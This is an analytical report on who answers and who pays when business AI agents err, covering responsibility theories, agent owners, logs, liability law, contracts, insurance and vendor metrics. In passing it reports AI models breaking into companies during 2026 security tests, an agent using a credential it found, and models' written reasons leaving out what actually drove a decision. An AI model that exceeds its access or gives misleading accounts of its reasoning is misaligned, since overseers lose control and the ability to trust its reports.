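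It is hard to see how a penalty would work for forty copies of an accounts-payable agent, any of which might have made the same mistake. After a model update, the penalty could also fall on an agent that had nothing to do with the error. For now, a forum can usefully hold only people and organisations to account.

### Who answers for one wrong payment

Suppose the agent misread invoice 3081 on a poor scan, a reviewer approved the double payment after fifteen seconds, and the firm lost $4,000. The table shows a hypothetical but ordinary chain of events behind that payment.

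| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | The model sometimes misreads poor scans | Improve the model or publish its error rates | Its customers, including the vendor |
| Vendor of the agent | The duplicate check searches only by invoice number | Add a search by supplier, date and amount | The deployer, under the contract |
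| Deployer | Many of its invoices arrive as poor scans | Test the agent on them first | Its owners and auditors |
| Accounts-payable manager | Reviewers have fifteen seconds per invoice | Reduce the quota or ask for more staff | The firm's directors |
| Reviewer | The invoice matched an open order | Search the payment records, with more time | The manager |

#### A responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can justly be blamed for what some machines do. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. An ordinary machine's manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. For example, if a candle burns down a house during normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes,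 the manufacturer is.

Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. In one of the paper's examples, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and no operator chose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which isn't realistic, or face a responsibility gap.

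The models inside today's agents mostly don't learn in this way after release, but their instructions, notes and documents still lead to behaviour that no manual lists. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would read this particular 8 as a 0, but the vendor knew that scans get misread and could have prevented the payment with a duplicate check that didn't depend on one digit.

Matthias seems too strict in dismissing statistical knowledge as a basis for responsibility. He argues that knowing that 97% of lifts perform well does not rule out an error, but a firm that knows its agent misreads one poor scan in a hundred, and uses it without another check, has chosen to take that risk. Even Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly disclosing their dangers.

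A responsibility gap could still open if the vendor replaced the model without telling anyone and the new model read scans worse. The deployer would have a duty to prevent bad payments but no way of knowing about the new risk. The vendor could detect the risk, but the contract might not require it to test the new model or give notice. In that case the contract would have caused the gap as much as the technology did, and a clause requiring notice would help close it. Matthias has since put more weight on corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

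#### Too many responsible parties

Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. In his view, people are answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. A lorry driver who hits a child through sheer bad luck still owes the family an explanation, and it would be disrespectful to walk away and call it chance.

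By this test, people at every stage of the chain are answerable for the double payment. Kiener sees a dilemma, because holding everyone answerable is impractical but singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Critics may object that answerability without blame is too weak to count as responsibility. Kiener replies that they would have to show why anyone needs blame once there is a fair and workable practice of answering. The reply is convincing for a firm that mainly wants its $4,000 back and fewer duplicates, but less so for someone who has suffered a serious injury and wants more than an explanation.

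*Uncovering the gap* argues that AI's responsibility gap reduces either to this older problem of "many hands" or to the question of whether groups can be responsible. The double payment supports the first option, since each party contributed something recognisable. Bovens describes how a forum can deal with many hands in practice. It can hold the organisation responsible as a whole, start with its head and work down the hierarchy, or judge each person by their own contribution. It could also hold any member responsible for everything, but that is rarely fair.

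A supplier whose payment was misdirected could therefore complain to the deployer without working out who was responsible. The deployer could then ask the vendor, manager and reviewer what each of them did. This makes Kiener's dilemma manageable for outsiders, but the deployer may be tempted to blame the reviewer and look no further.

#### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

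One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for a critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much cooling water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error". Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on their errors hid the part played by designers, managers and regulators.

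The reviewer of invoice 3081 is in a similar position. With fifteen seconds and a memo that repeated the agent's mistake, the reviewer had the least opportunity of anyone in the chain to prevent the payment, but is the easiest person to punish. Coworkers may well agree with the punishment, since Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold a human more responsible when the teammate is an AI. But a reviewer who has three minutes, the payment history and the authority to reject an invoice is as answerable as any other employee for approving it unread.

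### A named owner for every agent

The usual remedy is to name a human owner for each agent. Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing every agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work, and setting standards so that reviewers check work themselves instead of passing it on for someone else to check. They want to avoid an "accountability wedge", in which people see the AI employee as responsible even though the firm can hold only humans to account.

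Naming an owner also helps with Kiener's dilemma. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. Kiener now argues that the declaration doesn't have to create responsibility from nothing, because these people were already answerable along with others. By volunteering, they let others single them out without injustice. This justification fails if the owner had no part in the decisions and no real choice about the role. An employee who must own an agent that others selected, and that the employee may not switch off, is a crumple zone, absorbing blame for a system they don't control.

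An agent's owner doesn't need to check every decision it makes. Matthias notes that if every machine could have a human expert in control, nobody would need the machine. The owner answers for the controls on the agent, such as its tests, permissions and reviews, and needs enough authority, information and time to change them.

The owner of the accounts-payable agent should be able to pause it, narrow its permissions and refuse an update without approval from a manager whose targets depend on the number of invoices cleared. Useful information for the owner includes error counts, how many planted errors the reviewers caught, suppliers' complaints and advance notice of changes from the vendor. Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction between formal authority, the right to approve something, and real authority, the effective control that comes from initiative and information. An owner who signs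 a monthly report but learns about errors from angry suppliers has only formal authority.

People can easily underestimate the time it takes to own an agent. Suppose an owner examines 20 cases a week at six minutes each and spends another two hours on error reports and the vendor. That is four hours a week, so someone who does nothing else could own about ten different agents, while a finance manager who can spare half a day a week could own one. Forty copies of the same agent share one set of instructions, which needs only one owner, but that owner will have more bad cases to follow up as the volume grows.

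An agent's owner can become an owner in name only when the people who built the agent hand it over and move on. *Should you give your AI agent a name or the blame* (Smith, 2026) quotes Kathy Gersch, head of the consultancy Kotter, describing agents that people create and release into an organisation for others to find uses for. A firm can test whether an owner has real control by asking them to pause the agent for an hour on an ordinary working day and to list what has changed in it over the past month. If someone overrules the pause, or the owner doesn't know about the latest update, they own the agent in name only.

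The owner also needs a forum to answer to. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which people admire in officials, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can hold someone to account. A policy that owners must "take accountability" describes only the virtue. A mechanism could be a monthly meeting where the finance director or an internal auditor questions the owner about wrong payments and has the power to reward, discipline or replace the owner. If a director refused the owner's request for more reviewers, the forum should question that director too.

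### What logs prove

Any forum needs evidence, and an agent's log can provide a lot of it. A good log of the double payment would show that the agent extracted the number 3001, searched for it, found nothing and recommended payment. It would also show that the reviewer approved the invoice fifteen seconds after opening it. Such a log is better evidence than what a clerk remembers weeks later, provided it is complete and the agent can't alter it.

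The log doesn't show why the agent acted as it did. It can show that the agent opened the supplier's payment history before writing its memo, but not that the history influenced the memo. The model wrote the memo's stated reasons as part of its output, and they may leave out what actually determined its decision. Models' visible reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to how they reach their answers. Access to a model's internal workings might not settle the question either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that observing an agent's internal states wouldn't allow reliable inferences about its intent.

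People also give unreliable accounts of their reasons, but a manager can compare a clerk's story with other testimony, and the clerk risks something by lying. With an agent, the firm can run an experiment instead. It can give the agent the poor scan of the invoice 20 times and a clean scan 20 times. If the agent reads 3001 in 14 of the runs with the poor scan and in none with the clean one, the scan was very probably the cause. The firm can do this only if it has kept the original document, the agent's instructions and the version of the model, and if the vendor still offers that version.

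Logs can also lead people to blame the reviewer. The transaction log records the reviewer's name, the time and the approval, but not the vendor's decision to search for duplicates by number alone or the manager's decision to allow fifteen seconds per invoice. The firm should therefore keep a dated record of who chose the duplicate check, set the review quota and accepted each update, and what they knew at the time.

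## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A finance director can question an agent's owner about a bad payment, but that doesn't recover the money. The victim, the deployer, the vendor, the developer or an insurer has to bear the loss. When an employee causes the harm, courts usually make the employer pay.

### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a clerk carelessly emails a self-employed decorator's bank details to a stranger, who uses them to steal $3,000. If the firm had a duty to protect those details, the decorator can claim from it without showing that it hired or trained the clerk badly. But the firm doesn't have to pay if the clerk steals a neighbour's bicycle on a Saturday, because the theft has nothing to do with the clerk's work.

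Making firms liable for harm their clerks cause compensates victims, because firms can usually pay and clerks often can't. It also gives firms a reason to take care. Suppose clerks' careless emails cost outsiders $50,000 a year, and reviewing the emails would cost $20,000 and prevent four-fifths of that harm. A liable firm would avoid $40,000 in damages by paying for the review, for a net saving of $20,000. If only the clerks were liable, the review would save the firm nothing.

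Employers generally aren't liable in this way for harm caused by independent contractors. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) relies on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. It defines someone who acts for a firm as an employee if the firm has the right to decide how they do the work, even if it rarely uses that right. By this test, an AI agent looks more like an employee than a contractor, since the deployer writes its instructions, sets its permissions and can stop it at any time.

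Vicarious liability requires a wrong for which the employer can be held responsible. The clerk was negligent, meaning less careful than a reasonable person would have been. An AI agent that sends exactly the same email can't be negligent, because it isn't a person in law and can't owe anyone a duty of care. The table shows when this matters, assuming the victim has to prove negligence.

| How the harm happened | If a clerk did it | If an AI agent did it |
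|---|---|---|
| The firm trained, tested or supervised the worker carelessly | The firm pays | The firm pays |
| The firm was careful, but the worker made a mistake that a careful person would have avoided | The firm pays | Nobody pays, unless a court judges the agent as it would a clerk |
| The firm was careful, and a careful person might have made the same mistake | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |

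The decorator is therefore worse off with an agent than with a clerk only if the firm was careful and the agent made a mistake that would have been negligent if a person had made it. This is a narrower problem than nobody being liable for what AI does, but it could become common as firms get better at testing and supervising their agents.

### Proposals for agents

One proposal would apply agency law by analogy. A court would ask whether a clerk who sent the same email would have been negligent and, if so, make the firm pay. The decorator would then be in the same position whether a person or an agent processed the invoices. Critics can object that the comparison is artificial because agents and people make different mistakes. A clerk who misreads one digit in 2,000 invoices may have been careful enough, but the same standard could be too lenient for software that could easily have checked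 the digit against a second record. The analogy can also be hard to apply to acts that no clerk would attempt, such as searching unrelated files for a credential.

Another approach makes deployers liable for their own negligence. A common economic test is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. This rewards firms for testing agents, limiting their access and giving reviewers enough time. However, Hawthorne asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. For example, a well-run agent that handles 500,000 documents a year and sends one in 100,000 to the wrong person would create five victims a year. None of them could recover damages for negligence if the firm had taken every sensible precaution.

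Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable, and as evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. Negligence would then come close to strict liability in practice, but would be less predictable than an openly strict rule.

Under strict liability, the firm that deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, however careful the firm was. Victims don't have to investigate how the firm tested the agent, and the firm has to consider the harm that care doesn't prevent when it decides how much work to give the agent. But if strict liability applied only to agents, it could discourage firms from using them even where they do less harm than people. Suppose clerks misdirect 20 documents a year, ten of them negligently, while an agent misdirects 12. The firm would have to pay for all 12 of the agent's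 mistakes but only the clerks' ten negligent ones, even though the agent makes fewer mistakes.

Product liability puts the loss on the manufacturer of a defective product, who is often better placed than the deployer to improve it. But it is hard to say what counts as a defect in an agent. Every agent makes some mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the product is defective. The deployer's instructions or badly scanned documents may also have contributed to the error.

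Of these options, the analogy with a clerk is the most defensible for ordinary office work, because it keeps the protection outsiders have now and doesn't require a court to treat the agent as a person. For physical injuries, the argument for making a manufacturer pay without proof of negligence is stronger, because victims can lose far more and may have no relationship with the deployer.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

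In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided who pays when a company's software gives a customer wrong information. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction within days, and was refused. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

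Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers did not have to check one part of it against another.

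The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Because it didn't rely on vicarious liability, it never had to decide whether software could be negligent. It did not say which tests or safeguards would have been enough. Air Canada mentioned a defence based on its contract terms but did not provide the terms, so the tribunal found the defence unproved. A company with clearer terms and evidence of careful testing might defend itself more successfully.

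The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The small-claims decision doesn't bind the courts, and *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the lawyer Barry Sookman, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court reached a similar result in June 2026. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves.

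Both cases are about what software told people, and an agent that moves money or deletes records raises harder questions about causes and precautions. Still, the cases give deployers little reason to hope they can blame the agent. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

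### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. According to his complaint, all of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. US anti-discrimination laws cover an employer and "any agent" of the employer, and Mobley argued that Workday (the company, not its software) was such an agent because employers had delegated part of their hiring to it.

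In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but allowed those of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of its purpose. Workday's software allegedly took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, Lin reasoned, the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out applicants over forty would not be the employer's agent. She warned that treating software and human decision-makers differently would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*.

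Chang turns this contrast into a general test of how much of the decision the employer has handed over. A vendor that supplies a searchable database only provides a tool, while one whose software rejects applications before anyone reads them acts as an agent. Software that makes recommendations for a recruiter to review is harder to classify, so Chang would look at what the recruiter does in practice. If recruiters almost never overrule the software, the vendor has in effect made the decision.

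The law expects a principal to have control over its agent, but an employer can't inspect the rules inside a vendor's model. Chang argues that the employer can still switch off features, audit results, overrule individual decisions and end the contract, and that a right to control is enough for agency. But some courts require much more control before they treat an agent as an employee whose wrongs the principal must pay for. A vendor could therefore be directly liable as an agent without its customers being vicariously liable for everything it does.

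No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin preliminarily approved a collective action for age discrimination, which lets similar applicants join the case. On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California law to continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Lin held that a vendor acting as an agent would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. Lin then refused Workday an early appeal on the age claim, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

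In filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to dissolve the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions. Workday describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

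The case offers only limited guidance on the invoice agent. If the agent holds a supplier's invoices and managers always accept its recommendation, Chang's test would make the vendor a participant in the decision. But Mobley's claim depends on statutes that explicitly cover an employer's agents, whereas a supplier whose invoice the firm wrongly holds would usually just sue the firm for the price.

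### California and the autonomy defence

In California, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This rule comes from *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which Governor Newsom approved on 13 October 2025, and it covers developers, vendors and deployers.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) describes the bill as a precaution and says no defendant was known to have won with this argument. Its only example of an attempt is Air Canada's. It quotes a news report in which the airline calls its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but in the decision those words are the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument.

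The technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators then clarified that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. A deployer sued over the decorator's bank details can argue that nobody could have expected the error, that it took reasonable care, or that the vendor's faulty update was to blame, but it can't rely only on the claim that the agent decided to send them.

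The statute therefore doesn't create strict liability, and the decorator still has to prove a case. A deployer could also reuse much of the evidence for an autonomy defence to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. That argument should get weaker each time a similar failure becomes public, since a deployer can hardly claim in 2026 that nobody could foresee an agent using a credential it happened to find.

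A narrower Connecticut rule has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and counts software as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product.

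Several provisions suit AI agents well. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply. They must also presume a defect or causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions. It can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

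A company that puts its own name on another company's product and presents itself as the maker counts as a manufacturer. So does one that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. A retailer that sells a vendor's shopping agent under its own brand could therefore have to pay if a defect made the agent order the wrong medicine and a customer fell ill.

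The directive would not help the firm whose agent paid an impostor. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss of data. Money that an agent sends to the wrong account is not one of these losses, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also points out. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. PocketOS couldn't have used it to recover the cost of its deleted business records either. Claims under contract or ordinary negligence law remain available.

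EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and at least one is late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament. The Commission had earlier withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

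### What the contract leaves with the deployer

When an agent loses its own firm's money, whether the firm can pass the loss to anyone else depends heavily on its contract with the vendor. Business software contracts commonly contain four relevant kinds of term. A disclaimer limits what the vendor promises. For example, the vendor may state that outputs can be wrong and that the customer must check them. An exclusion removes the vendor's liability for certain losses, such as lost profits. A cap limits the total the vendor will pay. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's costs if an outsider makes a particular kind of claim.

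Suppose someone posing as one of the firm's suppliers sends a letter with new bank details. The agent reports in a memo that the letter agrees with the supplier's records, and a clerk approves the change without phoning the supplier. Over the next six weeks the firm sends $240,000 to the impostor. The bank recovers $20,000, but the firm still owes the real supplier, so it has lost $220,000.

The firm pays the vendor $4,000 a month, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, or $48,000. The vendor's indemnity covers only claims by outsiders, so it doesn't help the firm recover its own money. To recover anything, the firm has to prove that the vendor broke a promise in the contract, perhaps by failing to run the check on bank details described in its documentation.

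| Result of the claim | The vendor pays | The firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| The firm can't prove a breach | $0 | $220,000 |
| The firm proves a breach, with the cap | $48,000 | $172,000 |
| The firm proves a breach, with no cap | $220,000 | $0 |
| No cap, but the court blames the clerk for half the loss | $110,000 | $110,000 |

Even the $48,000 allowed under the cap may not be worth suing for. If the firm has a 50% chance of winning and would spend $30,000 on lawyers that it can't recover, it should expect to lose $6,000 by suing. With the same odds and legal costs but no cap, it could expect to gain $80,000 by suing for the whole loss. A cap can therefore save a vendor from paying even the capped amount, because customers don't sue.

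It also gives the vendor less reason to improve the product. Suppose the vendor has 500 customers like this one, each with a 2% chance of such a fraud every year. Together they can expect to lose $2.2 million a year, of which the vendor would pay at most $480,000. A better check that costs $600,000 a year and prevents half the frauds would cut those losses by $1.1 million, but it would save the vendor at most $240,000 in payouts. The vendor will therefore build it only if customers will pay more for it or might otherwise leave.

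There is still a reasonable case for caps. The vendor earns $48,000 a year from this customer and can't control how much money the customer lets the agent handle. The customer could have limited payments to new bank accounts or required a phone call. A vendor with unlimited liability would also have to charge careful customers for the losses of careless ones. The cap makes less sense for things only the vendor controls. A deployer with some bargaining power could ask for a higher cap on losses from unannounced model updates, or from the vendor's failure to run a check the contract specifies.

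Chang considers this kind of negotiation a normal part of the system and notes that Workday already negotiates indemnities with its customers. In that view, the law holds the party that made the decision liable to the victim, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. This works best between large companies. A small deployer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and will then keep most of the risk, however the law would otherwise have allocated it.

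Banks may leave losses with their customers too. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses it causes, according to ActuIA. *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Joshua Hong, 2026) reports that the bank is also blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Before connecting an agent, a firm should find out how its bank treats payments made by agents.

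### Insurance

Insurance can cover some of the losses the contract leaves with the firm, depending on the policy. A crime policy typically covers theft and fraud, a cyber policy covers break-ins and lost data, and a professional liability policy covers mistakes that harm clients. The crime policy might cover the impostor's $220,000, and the cyber or professional liability policy might cover the decorator's claim.

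A policy may cover AI expressly, exclude it or not mention it. If it doesn't mention AI, coverage can depend on older wording. Suppose a crime policy pays when a fraudster deceives "an employee". In the example, the letter deceived the agent first, and the clerk then relied on the agent's memo. The insurer could dispute whether that counts as deceiving an employee. If the agent had changed the details on its own, the firm might find that its "AI employee" wasn't an employee under the policy. The firm should describe the agent's actual powers to the insurer and get a written answer before anything goes wrong.

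The policy's limits also matter. If the firm bears the first $25,000 of the loss and the policy then pays up to $100,000 for this kind of fraud, the firm still loses $120,000. The insurer may then take over the firm's claim against the vendor, but the same $48,000 cap will apply.

An insurer could reward safe deployment by charging careful firms less. Suppose half of its customers phone suppliers to confirm new bank details and have a 0.5% chance of a $100,000 claim each year, while the rest don't phone and have a 2% chance. Expected annual claims are $500 for a careful firm and $2,000 for a careless one. If the insurer adds 40% for its costs and profit, the premiums would be $700 and $2,800. Confirming about ten changes a week by phone, at five minutes each, takes about 43 hours a year. That costs roughly $1,700 at $40 an hour, so the $2,100 discount alone would pay for the calls. If the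 insurer can't tell the two kinds of firm apart, it has to charge everyone about $1,750, and careful firms get no discount.

Insurers need good evidence to tell safer deployments from riskier ones. Past claims are of limited use when the agent's model changes every few months. A certificate from an independent tester could help, but only if it names the version of the agent, covers the permissions the deployer gives the agent and how the deployer reviews its work, and lapses after a major update until the agent is retested. A tester that depends on vendors for its fees has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence would come from the deployer's own records, such as how many planted errors its reviewers catch, provided the insurer can check them.

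Shared models are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a given year. It expects 20 claims a year, and if the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.4. If the firms use agents built on the same model and their claims have a correlation of 0.1, the earlier variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 44. A year two standard deviations above the average would then have about 109 claims, compared with 29 if the claims were independent. The insurer has to hold money for such a year, which raises premiums for everyone, and it may prefer to exclude the risk or limit how many of one vendor's customers it covers.

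Insurance can also make a firm less careful, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. It helps to make the firm pay the first $25,000 of a loss, or to make cover conditional on particular controls, though under such conditions a firm that skips one required phone call could lose its cover. New liability rules affect the price of insurance too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses expected that more litigation under AB 316 might raise insurance costs for public agencies that use AI.

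### Legal gaps and practical gaps

Victims can go unpaid because of a legal gap or a practical gap. A legal gap means that nobody would be liable even if all the facts were known and everyone had plenty of money. In a practical gap, somebody is liable but the victim can't prove it, can't afford to, or can't collect.

The clearest legal gap, shown in the first table, arises when a careful firm's agent makes a mistake that would have been negligent if a clerk had made it. Many courts also restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses. That restriction applies whether a person or an agent caused the loss, but it could affect many more victims if agents do more of the work. Legislators or courts could close the first gap by holding an agent's conduct to the standard expected of an employee. California's ban on the autonomy defence stops defendants from widening that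 gap but doesn't close it.

Existing law may already cover some cases that look like legal gaps. AI models broke into real companies during security tests in 2026, and *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) found no clear legal answer. But in several of these tests, people had left the internet connection open, and a court can judge that kind of carelessness without deciding anything new about AI. Liability would be harder to decide if a model broke into a company after its developer had isolated it properly.

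*Mobley v. Workday* shows that claims can be hard to prove even where a court accepts the legal theory. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, a magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and legal privilege protected it. Workday now argues that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, and that the data from discovery doesn't include applicants' ages. If Lin agrees and dissolves the collective, each applicant would have to sue alone, and few could afford to.

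A small claim may also not be worth pursuing. Moffatt recovered C$650.88 in damages without a lawyer because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal that decides small cases on written evidence, and because Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Someone with the same loss who had no screenshot and had to use an ordinary court might reasonably have given up. The decorator would have a similar problem, since the evidence showing which email exposed the bank details is in the firm's logs.

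A liable party may also be unable to pay. The impostor has disappeared with the $220,000, and a small vendor might go bankrupt if a faulty update led fifty customers to make the same claim in one week. Better liability rules wouldn't help those customers much. They would need a vendor with enough insurance or capital to pay many claims at once, and a deployer can ask for proof of this before signing.

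## What vendors claim and what deployments show

A firm choosing an agent usually sees the vendor's figures long before it has any of its own. Many of these figures are true, but the firm can't interpret them without knowing what was counted, by whom, out of what total, and compared with what.

### Restating a claim so that someone can test it

Microsoft promises that leaders can add intelligence to an organisation "without increasing headcount", but unchanged headcount doesn't show that the software did any work. A testable claim for the invoice job would be that, over a year, a department with the agent processed 20% more invoices than a similar department without it, in the same number of paid hours and without paying out more money in error. The hours would have to include contractors' time, and someone other than Microsoft would have to measure the results.

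Workday describes a firm that runs tens of thousands of agents under central management, but gives no results. A buyer could ask how long it takes to find and stop a particular agent, or what share of the agents have an owner who can list last month's changes.

Salesforce sells an AI agent called Agentforce and uses it to answer its own customers. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". The before-and-after figures make this more useful than a slogan, but staff numbers can also fall because a company has fewer customers, accepts longer queues or moves people to other departments. A testable claim would compare the share of all support cases that the agent solved correctly in one quarter with the share that staff solved correctly in a similar quarter before the agent arrived.

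Vendors also choose which customers to write about. Suppose an agent has no effect on costs, but its 200 customers' costs rise or fall for other reasons, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The five customers with the best results will still show an average saving of more than 20%, and the vendor can truthfully publish all five as case studies. A buyer learns more from the results of every customer that signed up in a given quarter, including those that later left.

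### Containment rates in customer service

Many published figures for customer-service agents are containment rates, the share of cases that end without reaching a human. Suppose 100 customers contact a firm and its agent passes 20 of them to staff. The containment rate is 80%, but if 10 of the other 80 customers gave up and 5 got wrong answers, the agent solved only 65 cases.

A firm can raise its containment rate, the share of cases that never reach staff, by making the service worse. Suppose 100 customers contact an agent, which solves 65 cases, and 20 customers use a button to reach staff, who solve nine in ten of the cases they receive. If the firm hides the button and 10 of those 20 customers give up, containment rises from 80% to 90%. The agent still solves 65 cases, but staff solve 9 instead of 18, so the total falls from 83 to 74.

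Savings calculated from containment have the same fault. The table is based on the assumptions that a case costs $6 when staff handle it and $1 when the agent does, and that five of the customers who gave up call back.

| | Cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Staff handle everything | $600 |
| Agent starts every case, and staff finish 20 | $220 |
| Staff handle five customers who call back | $30 more |
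| Staff correct five wrong answers at $20 each | $100 more |
| Staff review ten of the agent's chats at $3 each | $30 more |
| Full cost with the agent | $380 |

The vendor could use the first two rows to advertise a saving of $380, or 63%, but the firm saves $220, or 37%. That is still a good result, but one wrong answer that cost as much as the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt would more than cancel it.

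A better measure would count a case as solved only if the customer doesn't come back with the same problem within two weeks and a person who checks a sample finds that the answer was right. The first condition isn't enough on its own, because customers who have given up or still believe a wrong answer don't come back either. A satisfaction survey at the end of the chat can't replace the check, because Moffatt, who didn't yet know the answer was wrong, might well have given the chatbot a good score.

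Comparisons between agents and staff can also mislead when the two handle different cases. Suppose staff satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 70% of those with hard ones, while the agent satisfies 80% of customers with easy questions. If the agent takes all the easy questions, the firm will report 80% satisfaction for the agent and 70% for staff, even though staff do better on easy questions.

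The invoice agent's vendor could report the share of invoices that nobody sent back. The double payment of invoice 3081 would count as a success because the manager signed it.

### Klarna's customer-service agent

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, has published figures on its customer-service agent since February 2024, but it has not always used the same measures.

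| Date or period | Number of staff whose work the agent was said to do | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| First month, early 2024 | 700 | 2.3 million chats |
| 2024, in the filing for its share sale | more than 800 | $39 million saved in the year |
| 2025 | about 800 | 1.3 million errands a month |
| November 2025 | more than 853 | $60 million saved |

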